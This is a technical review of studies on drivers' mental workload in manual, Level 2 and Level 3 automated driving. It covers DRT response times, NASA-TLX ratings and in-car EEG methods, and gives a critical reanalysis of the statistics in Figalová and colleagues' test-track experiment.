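Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, used workload ratings and the DRT on the same drives. In March 2017, 16 people drove a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways, both manually and at Level 2. Eight owned Teslas, and seven of them used the automation daily. The other eight had never used any driving automation, including adaptive cruise control.

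Each participant made four drives in random order, using both modes on Amsterdam's busy ring road and on a straight, quiet motorway between Almere and Lelystad. Each drive had five minutes without the DRT and five minutes with it. The DRT signal was a tone, which the ISO standard doesn't specify, and participants responded with a button on the right index finger. After each drive, they filled in the raw NASA-TLX. A safety instructor sat beside them, and the experimenters repeatedly told them to stay attentive.

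| Group and road | Rated load, manual | Rated load, Level 2 | Response time, manual | Response time, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla owners, busy | 48 | 24 | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Tesla owners, quiet | 32 | 10 | 386 ms | 379 ms |
| Newcomers, busy | 43 | 43 | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| Newcomers, quiet | 30 | 25 | 420 ms | 451 ms |

The owners rated their workload about 23 points lower at Level 2 than in manual driving, and lower on all six scales. The newcomers' ratings fell by only 2 points, which was not significant. Yet across both groups, responses were 38 milliseconds slower at Level 2. A car at 100 km/h travels about a metre in that time, so the delay matters more as a sign of load than as a danger. For comparison, responses were 99 milliseconds slower on the ring road than on the quiet motorway, and 240 milliseconds slower when drivers were talking.

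The slowing at Level 2 was 64 milliseconds in busy traffic on the ring road and 13 milliseconds on the quiet motorway, although the difference between the two fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). Drivers did not miss significantly more signals at Level 2. Neither automation nor traffic had a detectable effect on heart rate or its variability, perhaps because talking and gripping the wheel disturbed the finger sensor.

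To rule out other causes of the slowing, Stapel and colleagues excluded signals during lane changes, in slow traffic and when a driver had switched the automation on or off without instruction. The slowing also remained when they excluded signals during speech. Competition between steering and pressing the button is an unlikely explanation, because it should have slowed responses in manual driving. The researchers also checked whether the DRT added to the load. Drivers rated mental demand at 32% without it and 37% with it. The paper reports this rise as significant (p = 0.027), but its test statistic, F(1,9) = 3.361, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, so the rise could well be due to chance.

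The study was small, and missing data left only 14 drivers in the DRT analysis. The eye tracker failed, so nobody could check how well the drivers were watching the road. The owners came from an online Tesla forum and may have given low ratings partly because they liked the car. All the drivers were told to supervise carefully and had an instructor beside them, so the results describe Level 2 as drivers are supposed to use it. A driver alone on a daily commute may behave differently.

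### Higher load or fading attention?

Slower responses don't necessarily mean higher load, because bored or drowsy drivers also respond slowly. Biondi points out that researchers have interpreted the same pattern in opposite ways. Biondi's own team found slower responses at Level 2 on the road and attributed them to low workload and declining vigilance. *Underload on the Road* similarly interprets highway results showing slower responses at Level 2 than in manual driving, and even slower ones in the second half of the Level 2 drive.

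Stapel and colleagues considered and rejected underload. Their drivers did not rate themselves sleepier on the KSS at Level 2, and responses did not slow down as the test went on. Neither finding is decisive, since sleepiness ratings depend on the driver's own judgement and five minutes is a short time to become bored. The traffic result is better evidence. If boredom had caused the slower responses, they should have slowed more on the quiet motorway, where most drivers were stuck behind a lorry, than on the ring road, but they did not.

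Higher load is therefore the more likely explanation for these drives, but not for every slow response at Level 2. After an hour on an empty motorway, the same 38-millisecond delay could mean that the driver has stopped paying attention.

### Why ratings and responses can disagree

One explanation is that the two methods measure different components of load. The NASA-TLX includes physical demand and frustration, which the DRT isn't meant to detect. A driver whose arms can rest may report less load overall even if supervising takes more thought. This can't fully explain the Tesla owners' ratings, though, because they also rated mental demand lower.

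Even the objective measures agreed only weakly in the 2024 highway study by Lohani and colleagues, in which people drove a different make of car on each visit, for at least 18 minutes in each mode. The intraclass correlation is the share of a measure's total variation that comes from stable differences between people. At Level 2 it was 0.80 for heart rate, 0.72 for heart rate variability, 0.69 for DRT response time and 0.62 for the proportion of signals that drivers detected, all lower than the 0.96 for alpha but still moderate to good.

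If all these measures reflected a single kind of load, they should rise and fall together. Lohani and colleagues estimated that at Level 2 one common factor accounted for 36% of the variation in a combined score, while several factors accounted for 67%. Some increase was expected because adding factors can't lower this figure, but the gap is wide, and they conclude that cognitive demand has several dimensions. However, the strongest correlations were between measures from the same instrument, such as response time and detection rate, so the factors may partly reflect the equipment.

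At Level 2, Lohani and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between alpha and response time, both between drivers (0.26) and between one driver's visits (0.19). If alpha falls and responses slow with load, the correlation should be negative. Slow responses with high alpha fit drowsiness or wandering attention better than high load. The correlations are too small to infer much about any one driver, but they are a reason not to treat both measures as simple gauges of load.

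Memory could also explain why ratings differ from DRT responses. The DRT records a reaction every few seconds, while a questionnaire at the end depends on what the driver remembers. After a Level 2 drive, someone might remember the calm stretches and forget how closely they watched a merging lorry. NASA's manual cites two simulations in which ratings given afterwards agreed well with ratings given at the time, but the participants watched a replay to refresh their memory, which drivers in road studies don't usually get to do. Memory is a less convincing explanation for the Dutch results, because each drive included only about ten minutes of testing.

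Stapel and colleagues favour a third explanation, that drivers underestimate how much effort it takes to supervise the car. In manual driving, a lapse of attention soon lets the car drift visibly towards the lane line. At Level 2 the car usually corrects the drift, so drivers get little feedback about how well they are supervising.

Load could feel lower while responses slow down in two ways, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose a driver mobilises 60 units of attention for manual driving and uses 45, leaving 15 for the tone. Level 2 feels easy, so the driver might mobilise only 45 units and use 35 for supervising, which leaves 10. Or the driver might still mobilise 60 and use 50 for supervising without noticing the extra demand, which also leaves 10. Automation has reduced the demand of the task in the first case and increased it in the second, but the DRT can't distinguish them because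 it reflects only the attention left over.

Underload theory doesn't fully explain the result. As Stapel and colleagues interpret the theory, a driver's capacity shrinks less than demand does, so drivers should have more capacity to spare at Level 2 than in manual driving and respond faster.

Hart notes that monitoring tasks with little to do can produce very high workload ratings because they are boring. The Dutch newcomers rated Level 2 about the same as manual driving, as did the drivers in the test-track experiment by Figalová and colleagues, who gave lower ratings only at Level 3. Drivers may therefore come to underestimate their workload as they gain experience and trust the system. That would be a safety problem, because an experienced driver who feels they have attention to spare may use it to read a message.

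## How is an EEG study run in a moving car?

EEG is difficult to record in a moving car because the brain responses of interest measure only a few microvolts, and a blink, a glance over the shoulder or a swaying cable can produce a much larger voltage. Drivers also move more when they steer than when they sit and watch, so a careless recording could show a difference between manual and automated driving that comes from movement rather than attention.

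### The road and the route

Ideally, the drives being compared differ only in the driver's role. Figalová and colleagues came close to this on Bosch's test track near Stuttgart. Legal and technical limits kept them from testing in real traffic. The car drove loops of about 2 km, at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the bends. In the automated modes it followed a stored GPS route, and in manual driving participants had to keep to the same speeds. Matching the speeds matters because vibration, noise and steering all change with speed.

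Researchers who study only Level 2 can use public roads, as Lohani, Cooper and colleagues did with four cars on highways in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving* (2021). They can fix the route but can't control the traffic, so the drives take a lot of planning. For example, *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026), a study without EEG, used a 72-minute route through Bowie, Maryland, that avoided highways and kept traffic lights to a minimum. The researchers scheduled drives for times with little traffic, and anyone who took a wrong turn had to go back and rejoin the route.

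### From arrival to questionnaire

A session on the Bosch track lasted two to two and a half hours, of which the three recorded drives took only about 50 minutes. Participants gave written consent, put on the EEG cap and rode to the track as passengers. A safety driver then briefed them and sat beside them throughout, ready to intervene. A prototype requires a safety driver, but participants may feel less responsible for watching the road when a professional is watching it too.

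Participants first drove one practice lap by hand while the safety driver coached them on their path and speed. They had no practice with the automation, and none had used an automated car before, so the novelty of the automation could explain part of any difference from manual driving. In *Mind2Drive* (2026), an EEG study on public roads in Durham, England, drivers had two sessions to get used to the car, the route and the equipment.

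Before each drive, a video explained what the car could do and what the driver had to do, and participants could ask questions. These instructions were crucial because the car drove the same way at Level 2 and Level 3, apart from one deliberate steering fault at Level 2.

People tire during a session and get used to the sounds, so the order of the drives matters. Figalová and colleagues used a balanced Latin square, in which each mode comes first, second and third equally often and follows each of the others equally often. Three modes require six orders, so a group of 30 has five people per order. This spreads the effects of tiredness evenly across the modes, but it doesn't fully remove the lasting effects of a particular drive. For example, someone who has just seen the car drift out of its lane at Level 2 may find it hard to relax at Level 3.

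Many studies also record a baseline. The driver may sit with eyes closed for a minute, which produces strong alpha and shows that person's peak alpha frequency. Researchers can then adjust the bands to the individual. For example, they might define alpha as the peak plus or minus 2 Hz and theta as the 4 Hz below that. A driver whose alpha peaks at 10 Hz then has the usual alpha and theta bands of 8–12 and 4–8 Hz, but one whose alpha peaks at 9 Hz has bands of 7–11 and 3–7 Hz. For ERPs, the baseline is the average voltage just before each sound, which researchers subtract from the response to that sound.

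Participants should complete questionnaires immediately after each drive, while the experience is fresh. On the Bosch track, participants first drove the car manually back to the starting point, then completed the NASA-TLX and the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale on a tablet. That short drive could have woken a drowsy participant or made the automated drives seem more like manual ones.

### Recording the EEG and timing the sounds

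Good preparation makes the later cleaning easier. *Mobile Electroencephalography for Studying Neural Control of Human Locomotion*, a 2021 review, advises researchers to set up the hardware to eliminate as much noise as possible before they record. Figalová and colleagues used 32 active electrodes, which amplify the signal at the scalp before it travels along the cable. They applied gel until the impedance (roughly, the electrical resistance) at each electrode was below 25 kilohms. Afterwards they judged their data rather insensitive, probably because of noise from the surroundings, and recommended keeping impedance below 10 kilohms.

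The need for good electrode contact also affects who can take part. Cisler and colleagues asked participants in their simulator study not to wear heavy eye make-up, braids, wigs or hair extensions. They also showed them how movement disturbs the recording and asked them to sit as still as possible, which a driver on a real road can't do.

To measure ERPs, researchers must know exactly when each sound began. The laptop that plays the sounds and the EEG amplifier have separate clocks, which drift apart. The Bosch experiment used Lab Streaming Layer, free software that time-stamps each reading and each sound and repeatedly measures the offset between the clocks. If every stamp were 30 milliseconds late, the P3a would appear 30 milliseconds early. An error that varied from sound to sound would misalign the peaks, making the averaged peak too low and too wide.

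The software can't correct a delay that occurs before the time stamp, such as one in a wireless link. Ascari, Marchenkova and colleagues (2021) measured such delays in *Validation of a Novel Wearable Multistream Data Acquisition and Analysis System*. They fixed all their devices to one board, shook and struck it, and compared when each device's motion sensor registered the movement.

### Cleaning the recording

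Figalová and colleagues cleaned their data with BeMoBIL, a standard sequence of steps for EEG from people in motion. The table shows which steps deal with the main disturbances.

| Disturbance | Effect on the recording | Steps that reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Blinks and eye movements | Large, slow swings, strongest at the forehead | Independent component analysis |
| Neck, jaw and forehead muscles | Fast, irregular activity | Independent component analysis, 30 Hz filter, removal of noisy stretches |
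| Mains hum | Steady wave at 50 Hz | Zapline-plus |
| Swaying cables, slipping electrodes | Slow drifts and sudden jumps | Filter for slow waves, replacement of bad electrodes, removal of sounds with jumps |

They first reduced the data to 500 readings a second and kept frequencies between 0.1 and 100 Hz. They then removed the mains hum with a tool described in *Zapline‐plus* (Klug and Kloosterman, 2022). It finds the frequency of the hum and its pattern across the electrodes, and removes that combination. It works through the recording in segments because the noise can change. The tool can also distort the EEG. In an extreme test with very strong hum, *Can We Push the “Quasi-Perfect Artifact Rejection” Even Closer to Perfection?* found that the original Zapline distorted frequencies between 30 and 50 Hz, though these lie well above theta and alpha.

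The software then looked for bad electrodes by comparing each electrode's signal with an estimate based on the others. If the correlation was below 0.78 more than half the time, it replaced the signal with a blend of the neighbouring signals, which adds no new information. This happened to about five of the 32 electrodes per person. Detection can vary from run to run, so *Using spontaneous eye blink-related brain activity to investigate cognitive load* ran it ten times and removed only the electrodes flagged more than four times.

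After subtracting the average of all the electrodes from each one, Figalová and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA). ICA treats the recording as a mixture of sources, each of which reaches the electrodes in a fixed pattern:

x(t) = A s(t)

Here x(t) is the list of voltages at the electrodes at time t, s(t) is the activity of the sources, and each column of A gives how strongly one source reaches each electrode. Given only x, the software searches for the A that makes the sources as statistically independent as possible. Suppose a blink always adds 100 microvolts at the forehead, 30 at Fz and 5 at Pz. Because these voltages rise and fall together, ICA can identify them as one component. Setting that component to zero and recombining the rest removes the 30 microvolts from Fz but keeps the brain activity that occurred during the blink.

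Slow drifts make the sources harder to separate, so the researchers ran ICA on a copy of the data without frequencies below 1.25 Hz. They then applied the result to the original data, which still contained the slower parts of the brain's response. *Contextual expectations in the real-world modulate low-frequency neural oscillations* uses the same method. The researchers then used a program called ICLabel to estimate the source of each component, and kept those most likely to come from the brain.

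They filtered out everything above 30 Hz and removed stretches of the recording with strong activity between 20 and 30 Hz, a typical sign of muscle activity. They then took one second of EEG around each sound and discarded it if the voltage jumped by more than 50 microvolts.

Each person heard 630 sounds per drive, or 1,890 in all. The paper reports that an average of 1,423 remained and gives this as 84%, but 1,423 is 75% of 1,890. The 84% apparently leaves out of the total any sounds already removed with the noisy stretches. Either figure is respectable for a moving car. In *Investigating Established EEG Parameter During Real-World Driving*, Protzak and Gramann (2018) used the same sound task and kept 86% of trials in a laboratory and 71% in a car on a closed runway.

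### How cleaning can bias the comparison

A driver who steers uses the arms, shoulders and neck more than one who sits still, and cleaning the EEG data may not remove all the effects of this extra movement. In *Driving Attention State Detection Based on GRU-EEGNet*, a simulator study on a road with many bends and slopes, the researchers tried several methods but couldn't completely filter out the effects of steering and pedal movements.

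One reason is that ICA assumes a fixed pattern for each source, and the pattern changes when the cap slips. In *Evaluation of a Dry EEG System for Application of Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Zander, Andreessen and colleagues (2017) measured electrode positions before and after people made typical driving movements in a parked car. The electrodes shifted by about 10 mm on average after head movements and 8 mm after arm movements. The cap had dry electrodes, and participants walked to another room for the measurements, so a gel cap might shift less during a drive.

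Averaging largely cancels out leftover muscle activity that is unrelated to the sounds. What remains makes the P3a less precise, but not larger or smaller on average. Band power comes from squared voltages, which can't cancel out, so any leftover noise within the band adds to it. A driver who moves more could therefore appear to have more theta.

*Preprocessing on the Go*, a 2026 review of EEG during walking, warns that removing too many components during cleaning can also remove brain activity. In *EEG-cleanse*, Rico-Olarte, Eskofier and Lopez (2025) cleaned recordings from people playing full-body games and kept over 70% of the electrodes but only about five brain components per session. Driving involves much less movement, but if researchers clean each drive separately, they could still remove more brain activity from the manual drive than from the automated one.

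Discarding noisy stretches can also change the comparison. If most of the rejected sounds in manual driving came during bends, the remaining data would mainly describe manual driving on the straights, while the Level 2 data would describe the whole loop. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many sounds they kept in each mode and on each part of the track. *Tracking of Mental Workload with a Mobile EEG Sensor*, a 2021 study, recorded how much data was lost at every step for a similar reason. Figalová and colleagues give only a total for the three drives, so readers can't tell whether manual driving lost more sounds.

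Cleaning the signal can't correct the problem if the ride itself changes brain activity. Henry, Bougard and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Electroencephalography Activity of Sensory Areas Linked to Car Sickness*, recorded nine front-seat passengers during a slalom drive. Theta and alpha activity over the back of the head changed as their symptoms did. People feel sick more easily when they aren't steering, so a slightly queasy driver at Level 3 could show a change in alpha that could be mistaken for a change in cognitive load.

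### How much noise averaging leaves

Assume that the background EEG after one sound varies by 5 microvolts. If 84% of the sounds in a drive are usable, each person has about 76 novel noises and 378 frequent beeps. Averaging reduces the noise to 5/√76, or 0.57 microvolts, for the novel noises and 5/√378, or 0.26 microvolts, for the beeps. The difference wave contains the noise of both averages, which combine as squares:

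√(5²/76 + 5²/378) ≈ 0.63 microvolts

If only 75% of the sounds are usable, the figure rises slightly, to 0.66. Most of the noise comes from the novel sounds because there are so few of them. Doubling the number of beeps would reduce the figure only from 0.63 to 0.60, while doubling the novel sounds would reduce it to 0.48. But drivers already hear each of the 30 novel sounds three times per drive, and more repetition could make them less surprising.

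Comparing two drives adds more noise, so the difference between one person's P3a in manual driving and at Level 2 has a noise of 0.63 × √2, or about 0.89 microvolts. A true effect of half a microvolt would be undetectable in that person and could easily appear reversed. Across 30 people, the noise in the average falls to 0.89/√30, or 0.16 microvolts, about a third of the effect. The real uncertainty is larger because people also differ in how automation affects them, but averaging over three electrodes and 50 milliseconds, as Figalová and colleagues did, removes some noise. An experiment of this size can therefore detect a half-microvolt effect in a group, but it can't show which drivers have it.

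### Checking that the method can detect load

If the EEG shows no difference between manual driving and Level 2, the load may be the same, or the recording may be too noisy to show a difference. To help tell which, researchers can include a positive control, a change that should affect the EEG, and check that it does. A useful control uses the same car, electrodes and data cleaning as the main comparison, and produces an effect of similar size. McDonnell and colleagues used eye closure as the check in their study on public roads. It shows that the equipment can record alpha, but its effect is much larger than expected from a modest change in load.

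Protzak and Gramann provide a positive control for ERPs. Their participants said a name aloud and heard a computer repeat it, but in 20% of trials the computer played only the last syllable. These errors should increase the P300, the family of positive peaks that includes the P3a and P3b. They did, both in the laboratory and at 40 km/h on the runway, where the difference was about 2.8 microvolts. An ERP can therefore be measured despite the vibration and movement of real driving. However, participants had to judge whether the name was correct, and the effect was more than five times the half microvolt in the example. The result doesn't show that a car study can detect small changes in a passive task.

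*EEG-Based Mental Workload Neurometric to Evaluate the Impact of Different Traffic* (Di Flumeri, Borghini and colleagues, 2018) is the best example of a study of load in real traffic. Twenty male students drove three laps of a 2.5 km circuit in Bologna, once at rush hour and once at a quieter time. The circuit included a one-lane residential street and a three-lane main road with two roundabouts. The researchers recorded 12 EEG channels.

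The researchers first checked that the conditions differed. Video showed that drivers met more vehicles at rush hour, and their average speed was lower. The researchers excluded three students who had met no more traffic at rush hour than at the quieter time, and one whose recording had failed. Drivers with eye trackers looked at the surroundings less on the busy main road than on the quiet street, as expected if the main road demanded more of them. The ratio of frontal theta to parietal alpha was also higher on the main road at rush hour than on the side street at the quieter time.

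The researchers then trained an algorithm for each driver on the easiest and hardest parts of the second lap and tested it on the third. They measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen moment on the hard road gets a higher load score than one on the easy road. The AUC was 0.74 in normal traffic and 0.73 at rush hour. Guessing should give 0.5, but the algorithm scored about 0.6 even when the researchers shuffled the labels, so its margin over chance was smaller than a comparison with 0.5 suggests. The load score rose with both traffic and road difficulty, but the NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly between rush hour and normal traffic.

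This is good evidence that EEG can distinguish easy from hard driving on a public road, but weaker evidence that it was measuring mental load. The hard road probably also required more steering, gear changes and glances at the mirrors, and the algorithm could have learned to recognise traces of those movements. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested the algorithm under very similar conditions. For a study of automation, a stricter control would add mental arithmetic in both manual and Level 2 driving, while keeping the driving the same within each mode. If the EEG changed with the arithmetic, a finding of no difference between the two modes would be more convincing.

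### Full caps, three electrodes and lighter systems

A full cap of 32 or 64 electrodes allows the most thorough cleaning of the signal, because ICA can't separate more sources than there are electrodes, and a bad electrode's signal has to be reconstructed from good electrodes nearby. But a cap is impractical for a daily commute because it needs gel, takes a long time to prepare and leaves drivers having to wash their hair.

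Three electrodes are enough to measure theta at Fz and alpha at Pz, with one to spare. But ICA can then separate at most three sources, and losing one electrode may mean losing a whole measure. Ascari and colleagues designed a light headset for cars, built around a pair of headphones, with seven electrodes, including Fz and Pz. In the Bologna results, the algorithm needed only three of the 11 available channels on average, but the channels it selected differed between drivers, so researchers would still need a fuller cap to calibrate a small system for each person.

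In *EEG-Based Cognitive Load Classification During Landmark-Based VR Navigation* (2025), frontal electrodes alone were enough to classify people's cognitive load as they navigated a virtual city, and adding parietal electrodes made the results worse. This is encouraging for light headsets, but frontal electrodes also pick up eye movements because they are close to the eyes. Harder driving usually involves more eye movements, so in a car, an algorithm that uses only frontal electrodes could be detecting those movements instead of cognitive load.

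Dry electrodes need no gel. In the study by Zander and colleagues, people put on a 16-electrode cap in under two minutes, and adjusting it took about five more. A running engine and air conditioning hardly affected how well an algorithm could classify the EEG, though the positive peak after rare images was smaller in the car than indoors. Comfort was a greater problem, as the median rating fell from 7.5 out of 10 after an hour to 3 after two, and four of the ten participants reported headaches. *Mind2Drive* also used 16 gel-free electrodes, but none on the midline of the head, so its recordings can't be compared directly with those from studies that measure theta at Fz and alpha at Pz.

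Other systems sit around the ears. *Measuring Correlates of Mental Workload During Simulated Driving Using cEEGrid Electrodes* describes C-shaped adhesive strips that are barely visible and need only a little gel. Scanlon and colleagues tested a related 10-channel grid on 28 people, who wore it under a 24-channel cap in a simulator. Both systems recorded higher theta, alpha and beta (a faster rhythm) when the car drove itself, and increases in all three over the hour. The grid has no electrodes on top of the head, so the researchers estimated the signals there by combining channels around the ear and face. The grid can follow broad changes in band power, but a small response centred on Fz, such as the P3a, would be much harder to detect. The simulator's seat didn't move, so the study didn't test the grid in motion.

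## What did the direct comparison of Level 2 and Level 3 find?

Figalová and colleagues had the same 30 people drive a car manually, supervise it at Level 2 and ride in it at Level 3, all on the Bosch test track. The drivers rated Level 3 least demanding and Level 2 about as demanding as manual driving. The EEG differed between manual driving and automation, but the published tests don't show a difference between Level 2 and Level 3.

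### One experiment in two papers

Figalová and colleagues published their results on theta, alpha and sleepiness in March 2023, in a four-page conference paper on fatigue that covers 23 drivers. They reported the P3a results in a longer paper covering 30 drivers, which they posted in June 2023, revised that November and published in a journal in 2024. Both papers include NASA-TLX ratings and report the lowest load at Level 3, so a reader could easily count them as two studies that agree.

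The two papers describe the same experiment. The car, track, speeds, drive lengths and €90 payment are the same in both. The clearest evidence is in the longer paper, where Figalová and colleagues mention that participants also filled in the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) and refer readers to the fatigue paper for the results. The lower load at Level 3 that both papers report therefore comes largely from the same ratings.

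The fatigue paper describes its findings as preliminary and doesn't explain why it covers only 23 people. They may have been the first to take part, or the ones with usable recordings. The theta and alpha results cover only 22, which can be worked out from the paper's repeated-measures ANOVA, a test of whether the averages for the same people differ between conditions. Dividing the second of the test's two degrees of freedom by the first gives the number of people minus one. For sleepiness this is 43.147/1.961 = 22, so 23 drivers. For theta and alpha it is 42/2 = 21, so 22 drivers.

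### Three drives in the same car

A recruitment company found the participants, 16 women and 14 men aged 22 to 64. Most drove every day. Each drive lasted about 17 minutes and included three 5.5-minute blocks of sounds with short pauses between them. The track was a former military landing strip with no other traffic.

Apart from one fault, the Level 2 and Level 3 drives differed only in what the experimenters told the driver. Before the Level 2 drive, they told the driver to supervise the system constantly and intervene if it failed. Before the Level 3 drive, they said the car could handle most situations and would give the driver enough notice to take over if it reached a limit. They said the driver could relax and enjoy the ride until then.

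About seven minutes into the Level 2 drive, the safety driver secretly triggered a fault that made the car drift slowly to the right on a straight section where there was nothing to hit. The driver was supposed to notice and correct the drift, and the safety driver stepped in if they didn't. Six of the 30 drivers (20%) missed it, even though it was early in the drive, they had just been told that supervising was their job, and they had nothing else to do. With so few drivers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%.

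At Level 3 there was no fault, no takeover request and no non-driving task. Figalová and colleagues wanted the drive to resemble normal Level 3 use, in which errors should be rare. As a result, the experiment can't show how well a Level 3 driver would have responded to a takeover request.

### The ratings

The table gives the average NASA-TLX ratings of all 30 drivers, apparently on scales from 0 to 20. On every scale, including performance, a higher number means a worse or more demanding drive. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual values, which lets readers compare measures with different units. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

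| Scale | Manual | Level 2 | Level 3 | Significant differences (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 6.8 | 7.4 | 3.8 | Manual and Level 3 (0.62), Level 2 and Level 3 (0.76) |
| Physical demand | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.2 | Manual and Level 3 (1.04), Level 2 and Level 3 (0.68) |
| Temporal demand | 4.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 | None |
| Performance | 4.2 | 5.5 | 2.5 | Level 2 and Level 3 (0.85) |
| Effort | 6.3 | 6.5 | 2.7 | Manual and Level 3 (0.73), Level 2 and Level 3 (0.77) |
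| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.7 | 3.9 | Level 2 and Level 3 (0.56) |
| **Average** | **5.4** | **5.9** | **3.0** | Manual and Level 3 (0.70), Level 2 and Level 3 (0.83) |

Converted to the usual 0-to-100 scale, the averages are 27 for manual driving, 29 for Level 2 and 15 for Level 3. Even manual driving took little effort on an empty track. In a study by Stapel and colleagues, drivers new to automation gave manual driving a similar rating, 30, on a quiet Dutch motorway.

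The gap between Level 2 and Level 3 is the best-supported difference between them in the experiment. It appears on five of the six scales separately, so it doesn't depend on averaging the scales, a practice Bolton and colleagues reject. Four of those five results survive a correction for testing six scales, but the result for frustration does not. Its printed p-value of .0032 must be an error, since F(2,58) = 3.669 corresponds to .032.

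Figalová and colleagues predicted no difference between Level 2 and manual driving and found no significant one, but this doesn't show that the two are equally demanding. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from Level 2 being about 5 points easier than manual driving to about 9 points harder, out of 100.

In the fatigue paper, the comparison between Level 2 and manual driving changes with the sample. Its 23 drivers rated manual driving 14.0 points harder than Level 3 and Level 2 11.0 points harder, so Level 2 came out slightly easier than manual driving. Among all 30 drivers, it came out slightly harder. These figures seem to be totals over the six scales, out of 120. If so, and if the 23 are among the 30, the other seven must have rated Level 2 about 22 points higher than manual driving on average, which was enough to reverse the result.

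### A misprinted difference

The November 2023 revision gives the difference in average rating between manual driving and Level 3 as 3.508, which doesn't match the paper's other averages. The six averages add up to 32.53 for manual driving and 18.03 for Level 3, so the difference is 14.50 in total, or 2.42 per scale. An earlier version of the manuscript also gives the total as 14.50.

The effect sizes also point to 2.42 rather than 3.508. Within each analysis, the paper calculates d by dividing every difference by the same spread. Level 2 and Level 3 differ by 2.88 with d = 0.834, which implies a spread of 3.46. Dividing 2.42 by 3.46 gives 0.70, which matches the printed 0.699, while a difference of 3.508 would have given a d of about 1.01.

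The wrong number is probably the test statistic, t, copied into the wrong place. For two conditions with the same n people,

t = difference / √(2 × MSE / n)

where MSE is the error variance of the ANOVA. The three totals and the published F value of 10.097 imply an MSE of about 256.2. With a difference of 14.50 and 30 people, t is 14.50/√(2 × 256.2/30), or 3.508.

The mistake doesn't affect the result's significance or effect size, but it makes the difference look almost 50% larger than it was. It would also make the gap between manual driving and Level 3 look larger than the gap between Level 2 and Level 3, when it was actually smaller. Anyone quoting the figure from the journal version should first check it against the six scales.

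### The response to novel sounds

The P3a, the brain's response to an unexpected sound, averaged 1.436 microvolts in manual driving, 1.046 at Level 2 (27% smaller than in manual driving) and 0.920 at Level 3 (36% smaller). These results contradicted both predictions made by Figalová and colleagues, who had expected no change at Level 2 and a larger P3a at Level 3 because earlier simulator studies suggested that automation frees attention for other things.

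They averaged all three drives together, found the peak at 354 milliseconds after the sound, and measured every drive around that point. This was sensible, because choosing a separate window for each drive would have given them more chances to find a difference by luck.

They then ran two tests, comparing each level with manual driving. In their statistical model, the P3a was 0.576 microvolts smaller at Level 3 than in manual driving (standard error 0.208, p = .011) and 0.422 microvolts smaller at Level 2 (standard error 0.211, p = .045). The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but dividing the differences between the averages by the spread between people gives a d of roughly 0.46 for Level 3 and 0.36 for Level 2.

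The Level 2 result is only just significant, and the model's estimates for both levels are larger than the gaps between the averages, which are 0.516 microvolts for Level 3 and 0.390 for Level 2. The model allows for missing data, and one person's recording from one drive was missing, but a single missing recording shouldn't change both gaps by different amounts. If the true estimate for Level 2 were 0.390 with the same standard error, the p-value would be about .07. The Level 3 result would remain significant.

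Figalová and colleagues did not test Level 2 against Level 3, but their two estimates imply that the P3a was about 0.15 microvolts smaller at Level 3. The standard error of that difference should be about 0.21, close to the standard errors of the two estimates, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.26 to 0.57. The P3a could therefore be the same size at both levels, or it could differ by as much as it did between manual driving and Level 3. If the true difference is 0.15 microvolts, a similar experiment would need more than 400 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

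The ratings for Level 2 were closer to those for manual driving, while the P3a at Level 2 was closer to that at Level 3. If the P3a measured only the attention left over from driving, it should have been largest during the easiest drive, but it was smallest. Figalová and colleagues therefore suggest that the driver's goals also affect the P3a, but their experiment can't separate this from the effects of load.

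### Theta, alpha and sleepiness

In the fatigue paper, the KSS, theta and alpha all differ significantly between manual driving and Level 3. None of them differs significantly between Level 2 and either manual driving or Level 3.

| Measure | Drivers | Level 3 compared with manual driving | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness (KSS) | 23 | 0.83 points higher | .039 | 0.41 |
| Theta, share of total power at Fz | 22 | 0.013 lower | .010 | 0.25 |
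| Alpha, share of total power at Fz | 22 | 0.028 higher | .016 | 0.41 |

These effects are modest. A d of 0.41 means that if you picked one Level 3 recording and one manual recording at random, the Level 3 recording would have the larger alpha share about 61% of the time. Driving mode accounted for an estimated 2% of the variation in alpha and less than 1% in theta. A driver-monitoring system couldn't use differences this small to tell what a particular person was doing.

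Drivers also felt sleepier at Level 3, which gives some support to Figalová and colleagues' interpretation of the higher alpha as fatigue. But Figalová and colleagues report only the difference in KSS, 0.83, without the averages, so the rise could be from very alert to alert, or from tired to sleepy. They also don't report whether the drivers whose alpha rose were the ones who felt sleepier, which would have tested the interpretation better than showing that both group averages rose.

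Because the paper uses shares of total power, an increase in alpha power alone could also have lowered theta's share. Alpha's share was 2.8 percentage points higher at Level 3, so the shares of all other frequencies together were 2.8 points lower. If only alpha power had changed, those shares would have fallen in proportion to their size. Theta's share would then have fallen by 1.3 points only if theta made up 46% of the power outside the alpha band. That seems too much for a recording that also included the slow waves below theta, which are usually strong. So theta power probably did fall somewhat, unless those slow waves grew as well.

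For most of the drive, the drivers heard a beep, a laugh or a helicopter through headphones every second or two. The fatigue paper never mentions these sounds, so its readers could easily assume the ride was quiet. The sounds could have kept the drivers more awake than a real Level 3 ride would, or they could have irritated them. Either way, the drive was not the "monotonous, non-stimulating task" that the study was meant to examine.

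### What the abstracts claim

The abstract of the fatigue paper reports "increased sleepiness in L3 drives compared to L2 and manual drives" and lower workload, and cites both self-ratings and EEG as evidence. The tests support only part of this, because the only significant differences reported for sleepiness and for EEG theta and alpha are between Level 3 and manual driving. NASA-TLX workload ratings were lower at Level 3 than at Level 2 (d = 0.54, p = .020).

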